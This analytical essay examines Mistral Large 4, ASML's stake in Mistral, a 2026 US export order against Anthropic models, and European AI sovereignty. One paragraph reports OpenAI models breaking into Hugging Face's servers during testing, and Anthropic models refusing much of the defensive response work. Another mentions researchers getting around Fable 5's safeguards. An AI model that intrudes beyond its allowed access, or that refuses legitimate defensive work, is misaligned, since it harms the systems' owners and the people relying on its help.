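The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Mistral says Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and using fewer generally means less computing. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) described high running costs as the preview's biggest flaw, and Nolan reports that comparable open models did each task for less than a quarter of the price. The final version cut the cost of an average task on the Intelligence Index from $4.21 to $2.06.

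That is still more expensive than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost $1.27 per task in October and scored 55. A customer who only wants good answers over the internet would get better ones for less money from OpenAI. Efficiency is a stronger argument for choosing Mistral over other open-weight models than over closed ones.

Customisation is harder to judge. Mistral built Large 4 with the same training tools that it sells to customers as Forge, but general benchmarks don't measure how well a customised version would perform. A 26-point model trained on ASML's code could outperform a 59-point model that wasn't, though a better starting model may also need less adapting.

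Mistral's best argument is control, because a customer who has downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever happens to the supplier. Stock said "business continuity" was the top request from customers in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. In June 2026 a US export-control order had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its best models for nearly three weeks. The licence for Large 4 allows free commercial use, though Maier notes that companies offering the model as a service need a separate agreement with Mistral.

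An incident in July supports the case for open weights, but not necessarily for Mistral. During testing, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face's team tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but these refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral's Large 4 didn't exist yet, but customers willing to use Chinese models have several alternatives to it, some of them stronger.

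The main objection is that Mistral can't stay near the frontier while its rivals spend so much more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, about 250 times the Series C. Stock himself said, in praise of Mistral's efficiency, that the cluster behind Large 4 was "a fraction of what all the competitors use". It is impressive that a 10-megawatt cluster produced the best open-weight model outside China. Franzen cautions that exact comparisons are difficult because developers don't report their training compute consistently.

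More computing would probably help Mistral by letting it train larger models and run more experiments at once. When the preview came out, Lample expected Large 4 itself to improve with further reinforcement learning and more training capacity. But the American developers are expanding too, so Mistral could reach its 200 megawatts and still be just as far behind. For now, "pushing the frontier" fairly describes Mistral's work only among open-weight models made outside China.

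## Whether the deal makes Europe less dependent on American AI

Much of the praise for the ASML deal came from politicians and investors who hoped a stronger Mistral would let Europe rely less on American AI. They usually called this goal "sovereign AI", a term with at least three meanings.

Mistral AI defines it by what the user keeps control of:

- data, which stay inside the organisation
- models, which the organisation can control and customise
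- computing power, which is private and predictable
- running systems, which the organisation can fully control and audit

This definition comes from a company describing what it sells, but it is useful because anyone can check it for a particular customer. ASML does well on data if it keeps to Fouquet's rule that none leave the company, and on models if its contract lets it keep the ones Mistral adapts for it.

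Other people mean European ownership, which is separate from control. A Dutch hospital that runs an American open-weight model on its own servers has all four kinds of control without a European supplier. If its staff instead typed patient records into Mistral's public chat assistant, the hospital would have a European supplier but very little control.

In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defined digital sovereignty as still being able to use critical technology during a geopolitical conflict. He rejected the most demanding standard, self-sufficiency, under which Europe would make everything itself, including the chips. Even the United States isn't self-sufficient, since it depends on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. Holz's definition suggests a practical test,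 which is to ask what would stop working in Europe, and how soon, if the United States stopped cooperating.

### Three hard cases

Mistral trained Large 4 on Nvidia chips. If the United States banned sales of those chips to Europe, Mistral could keep running the model on the chips already installed. But it couldn't build its next data centre as planned, and its models would probably fall further behind within a year or two. The United States already restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so a ban on sales to Europe isn't far-fetched. Even with its own model, Europe would therefore still depend on American chips, but it would lose capability gradually instead of losing access overnight, which would leave time to negotiate or find other chips.

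Europe would also have bargaining power because Nvidia's chips can't be made without ASML's machines, but ASML had that power before it invested in Mistral. The United States can also put pressure on Europe. In 2019 American officials pressed the Netherlands to stop ASML from sending its most advanced machine to China, according to a Bloomberg article in the Gulf Times.

Rival open-weight models are a bigger problem for Mistral. A European company can download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that scores higher than Large 4, and run it on its own servers. The company then has nearly everything on Mistral's list, and nobody can take the model away. If user control is all that matters, Europe could have had it without ASML's €1.3 billion.

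A company that releases the weights of one model may keep those of the next version private. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's article that nobody should count on companies continuing to release their weights, and concluded that Europe needs several developers of its own. His warning also applies to Mistral, which kept the weights of Magistral Medium private. Auditing is also harder than the list implies, because a download doesn't include the training data, where a hidden flaw may have started.

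The agreement of July 2026 could lead, for example, to Microsoft renting most of a data centre that Mistral runs near Paris. The building and its operator would be European, but a business using AI there through Microsoft's cloud would still have an American supplier, which the US government can order to stop serving it. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, US law enforcement can also make American technology companies hand over data they store abroad.

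A business that rented the next row of machines directly from Mistral would avoid the first problem and much of the second. Some of the second might remain, because American courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do business in the United States, as Mistral does.

A month before the Microsoft agreement, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, warned about this kind of arrangement in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that new data centres in France would not solve the problem of data sovereignty if American giants used most of the computing power. By that reasoning, only the capacity that Microsoft doesn't rent counts towards sovereignty. The council also argued that having the servers in France would not prevent a "kill switch", the remote suspension of a service.

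### Can Washington cut Europe off?

Put together, the statements of the deal's supporters in September 2025 amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Foreign suppliers can cut off Europe's access to AI.
2. Mistral is European, so it offers protection against this.
3. ASML's investment kept Mistral European.
4. Mistral's models are good enough to replace American ones.

The first premise was hypothetical when ASML signed. Nine months later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order covering two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyberdefence. The table is based on Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

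| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and trusted partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | US order takes effect | None |
| 26 June | US government approves a partial return | Some US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 30 June | US government lifts the controls | No immediate change for Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Users worldwide (Fable 5), with Mythos 5 also restored |

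According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. People often describe it more narrowly, as a ban on Europeans or on users outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

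European companies therefore lost access to two models that had been out for three days. Few can have built much around them, so the direct damage was probably small. But it worried people that this had happened at all, without warning, and that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

A European customer could have done nothing to avoid the order, even if it wasn't aimed at Europe. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fortune (2026) suggested that it may have had more to do with Anthropic, which President Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company", than with foreign use of AI. Lifting the restrictions was also up to the US government and Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted them after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including finding and fixing security risks,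 DW reported.

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute agreed that the danger was real but didn't think Europe should respond by building its own models. He told the Science Media Center, The Decoder's source, that Europe should secure access through contracts, tie them to investment in data centres and back them with credible trade threats. An ordinary contract wouldn't have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Trade threats are more promising because they put pressure on the government that gives the orders. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* recommends a gentler approach, a permanent forum where the two sides would settle such conflicts. Europe could use either approach and still have its own AI developer.

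The first premise is true, but easy to exaggerate. The French council considers a large or long-lasting cut-off unlikely for traditional services such as office software and cloud hosting, but it cites smaller ones that have already happened. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

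### How European is Mistral?

Mistral's founders are French, its head office is in Paris and its largest shareholder after the Series C was Dutch. Most of the other investors named in that round were American, and a South Korean company led the next one. The announcements don't give the founders' stake or the total held by American funds, so they don't show whether Europeans own most of the shares.

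For a customer worried about being cut off, where Mistral is based matters more than who owns its shares. A French company answers to French and European law, and an American fund with a few percent of the shares can't order it to suspend a model. The US government's one possible means of control is its export rules. It has applied them to foreign products made with American technology, and Mistral trains its models on American chips. Even if it used those rules against Mistral, a customer that had already downloaded the weights could in practice keep running the model.

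American shareholders could make more difference to Mistral's future. Venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling their shares when a start-up goes public or finds a buyer. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, told Landauro and Howcroft in September 2026 that a stock market listing was an option but its timing was "still up in the air". If Mistral never listed, the funds would have good reason to welcome a rich American buyer.

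Public European money is a partial counterweight. France's Bpifrance has been a shareholder since the seed round, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined it in the Series D. More significantly, the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund co-led that round. A fund with a political purpose may be more patient than a venture capital firm and less willing to sell to an American company.

It probably can't prevent a sale, though. Mistral hasn't disclosed how much the fund invested. If it had put in €500 million, about a tenth of its planned size, it would own:

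€0.5 billion / €21 billion = 2.4%

The European Commission doesn't have a direct vote on Mistral's affairs either, because EQT, a private firm, manages the fund.

Governments can also help by buying from Mistral or finding it customers. President Macron directly encouraged large French companies to work with Mistral, according to the Gulf Times. At the time of the ASML deal, about half the value of Mistral's contracts came from inside the EU. The French council thinks Europe has done too little to create demand for its own suppliers. It wants public bodies to favour European suppliers and large industrial firms to buy more from them. Such orders would make Mistral less reliant on foreign investors, and ASML's order is an early example from a private company.

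### Did ASML prevent an American takeover?

Verdict wrote after the deal that ASML's investment was "helping keep at bay the threat of US ownership". It mentioned rumours of American bidders and said Microsoft had at some point considered buying Mistral, but gave no source for either.

The Apple rumour has a clearer origin. On 26 August 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Apple had internally discussed buying Mistral. Reuters said in *Apple internally discussed buying Mistral, Perplexity, the Information reports* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the discussions. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple still debating Mistral and Perplexity M&A amid looming Google Search shakeup*, The Information also reported that Eddy Cue, a senior executive, favoured an acquisition, that other executives resisted, and that Apple was telling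 bankers it would keep to smaller AI deals.

Other articles made the interest look broader than it was. The investor and blogger M.G. Siegler, for example, quoted the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman on why Mistral would suit Apple, but Gurman was giving an opinion about a possible purchase, not reporting a bid. The evidence for Apple's interest is one well-sourced report that its executives had discussed buying Mistral. It doesn't establish that Apple made an offer, or that the founders would have considered one.

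Buying Mistral would also probably have required Apple to spend far more than it ever had on an acquisition. Its largest, the headphone maker Beats, cost $3 billion in 2014, and the Series C valued Mistral at more than four times that.

ASML's 11% stake is a weak defence against a foreign takeover, because ASML can't outvote the other owners. The cash was more useful, because a start-up that is running out of money may have to sell itself, and Mistral was not short of money after the Series C. French law offers stronger protection than either, because the government can review and block a non-European company's purchase of a French firm that does AI research.

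Without ASML, Mistral would more likely have found another minority investor than an American owner. Besides its talks with MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, it had held preliminary talks with the German software company SAP, according to the Bloomberg article. The deal therefore probably made Mistral's largest new shareholder a Dutch manufacturer instead of an Emirati fund. That is a gain for people who care about European ownership, but a much smaller one than preventing a sale to Apple or Microsoft would have been.

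### Are the models good enough to replace American ones?

Mistral's Large 4 scores less than half as much as the best American models on general tests. Mistral was even further behind in June 2026, when Europe's dependence on American AI became an urgent question, because Large 4 didn't exist yet. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that month that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, and that Europe also lacked large data centres and enough power generation. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin nonetheless thought Europe had to develop and operate capable models of its own.

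Fouquet addressed the problem of quality when he defended the deal in Het Financieele Dagblad. In the translation posted by molf, he predicted that all AI models would be similar in the long run, so what mattered was using them in a well-protected environment. If he is right, a European company gives up little by choosing Mistral. A year later, the quality gap was still large. The French council suspected that the best AI was instead changing from a cheap commodity into a scarce resource that a few companies and governments control.

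A weaker model can still be useful as a backup. Suppose an American model resolves 90 of every 100 customer questions a company receives, and Mistral's resolves 70. Choosing Mistral would leave 20 more questions for the staff. But if the US government ordered the American model shut off, a company with Mistral's model ready to run could still resolve 70 questions automatically, while the staff of a company without a replacement would have to handle all 100. Companies may therefore do best to use the American model and keep the European one in reserve.

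A company has to prepare a backup model in advance, which costs money. Its engineers have to adapt its software to the second model and test it, and it needs chips to run the model. If every European customer of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google switched to Mistral in the same week, the 44 megawatts of computing capacity that Mistral planned to have running by mid-2026 would almost certainly not be enough.

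The events of June didn't show that companies needed this insurance either. A business that lost Fable 5 could use one of Anthropic's older models the same afternoon, or switch to OpenAI, and either would have been stronger than anything Mistral offered. Mistral becomes important if the United States restricts most of its good models at once, or if a customer has secrets it won't send to an American cloud. The second situation is much more common, and ASML was in it.

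Mistral isn't yet a substitute for American AI in the most demanding work. Mythos 5 found and exploited software flaws better than any other model, so losing access to a model like that leaves European defenders worse off, even if they have other tools. Röttger doubts that Europe can ever build its equal in competition with the United States. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich thinks Europe could try through joint investment on the scale of Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries built together. ASML's €1.3 billion is large for a European AI investment but small for a project of that scale.

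### What officials said, and what ASML said

The first political reactions were enthusiastic. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, called ASML's stake "a game-changer for Europe" in Reuters' *Analysis-ASML-Mistral AI deal boosts Europe tech hopes as Trump rivalry heats up* (2025), and was especially pleased that a European investor was backing a European AI company. Her Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis told Bloomberg that technological sovereignty was no longer optional. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said more cautiously that Europe needed its own digital capacities. The analysts Reuters consulted thought the practical benefits were still unclear and mostly treated the deal as a political message.

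*'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) describes how French politicians raised the alarm after the Anthropic order. Benjamin Haddad, the minister delegate for Europe, said that Europe couldn't settle for depending on technologies that others design, fund and control. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate in the 2027 presidential election, warned that a country relying on others could be "unplugged overnight", and listed Mistral among France's assets. Jordan Bardella, the president of the far-right National Rally, wanted France to speed up its support for Mistral. Such broad agreement makes more public money likely, whoever wins the election.

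The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his Fable 5 back, then called for the Netherlands to develop its own models faster. He didn't mention that ASML, the largest Dutch technology company, had already bought a share of the French developer Mistral. Sovereignty can mean either national or European control, and if each European country wants its own developer, Europe will find it hard to pay for even one good one.

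ASML has consistently denied that European sovereignty was its motive. Fouquet told Het Financieele Dagblad that "sovereignty has never been the goal", though he added that ASML would be happy if the deal contributed to it. *The Mistral deal* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that he told the Financial Times ASML hadn't chosen Mistral for being European and that any help to European sovereignty was an "additional benefit". Mensch called the shared European identity "the cherry on the cake".

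Janardan Menon, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that ASML didn't need to invest in an AI company to use AI in its machines, and thought geopolitics was the main reason for the deal. Sander Tordoir, chief economist at the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, called the deal a bet on a sovereign technology ecosystem. Unnamed sources had earlier told Reuters much the same.

ASML's denials are weak evidence, because the company had good reason to make them whether or not they were true. It sells to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States and avoids taking sides between governments. Menon's argument isn't decisive either. ASML didn't need to buy shares, so it had some further reason, but that could just as well have been the hope of a good return. Wouter Huygen, head of the AI consultancy Rewire, thought ASML wanted both influence over an important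 technology and European sovereignty. That seems the most plausible reading, though the commercial reason probably came first.

ASML has since become more willing to talk about sovereignty. In May 2026, ASML's Christophe Fouquet and Mistral's Arthur Mensch joined the heads of Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in a newspaper article, republished by ASML (2026), that called for strong support for "homegrown European innovation" as a condition of long-term sovereignty. The article doesn't discuss the Mistral deal.

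### The AI Act

Fouquet and Mensch had campaigned together before the deal. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) lists ASML and Mistral among the companies. Fouquet's name is on the letter published by the EU AI Champions Initiative, the industry group behind it, and the news site DIGIT names Mensch as another signatory.

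The signatories wanted to delay two sets of rules, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. One covers general-purpose models like those Mistral develops, and was due to apply the following month. The other covers high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete.

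The next day the Commission refused to pause the AI Act. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," Regnier said in Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). The following week, Open Future's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), signed by more than 50 civil society organisations and experts, argued that a delay would weaken accountability and the protection of fundamental rights.

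A year later the companies got part of what they had asked for. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. The new deadlines are December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site. These delays of 16 and 12 months are shorter than the two years requested. The rules for general-purpose models, which apply most directly to Mistral's business, were not delayed. They took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as planned.

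A longer pause might not have made Europe less dependent, because the AI Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, so OpenAI and Google would have had the extra time too. A pause would favour Mistral only if complying with the rules took a larger share of its revenue, which is plausible because some compliance work costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one. If that work cost €5 million a year, it would have been 1.7% of Mistral's annual recurring revenue in September 2025 and about 0.05% of OpenAI's. But €5 million is less than a third of what it cost to train Large 4 once, so the AI Act is unlikely to be the main reason Mistral is behind.
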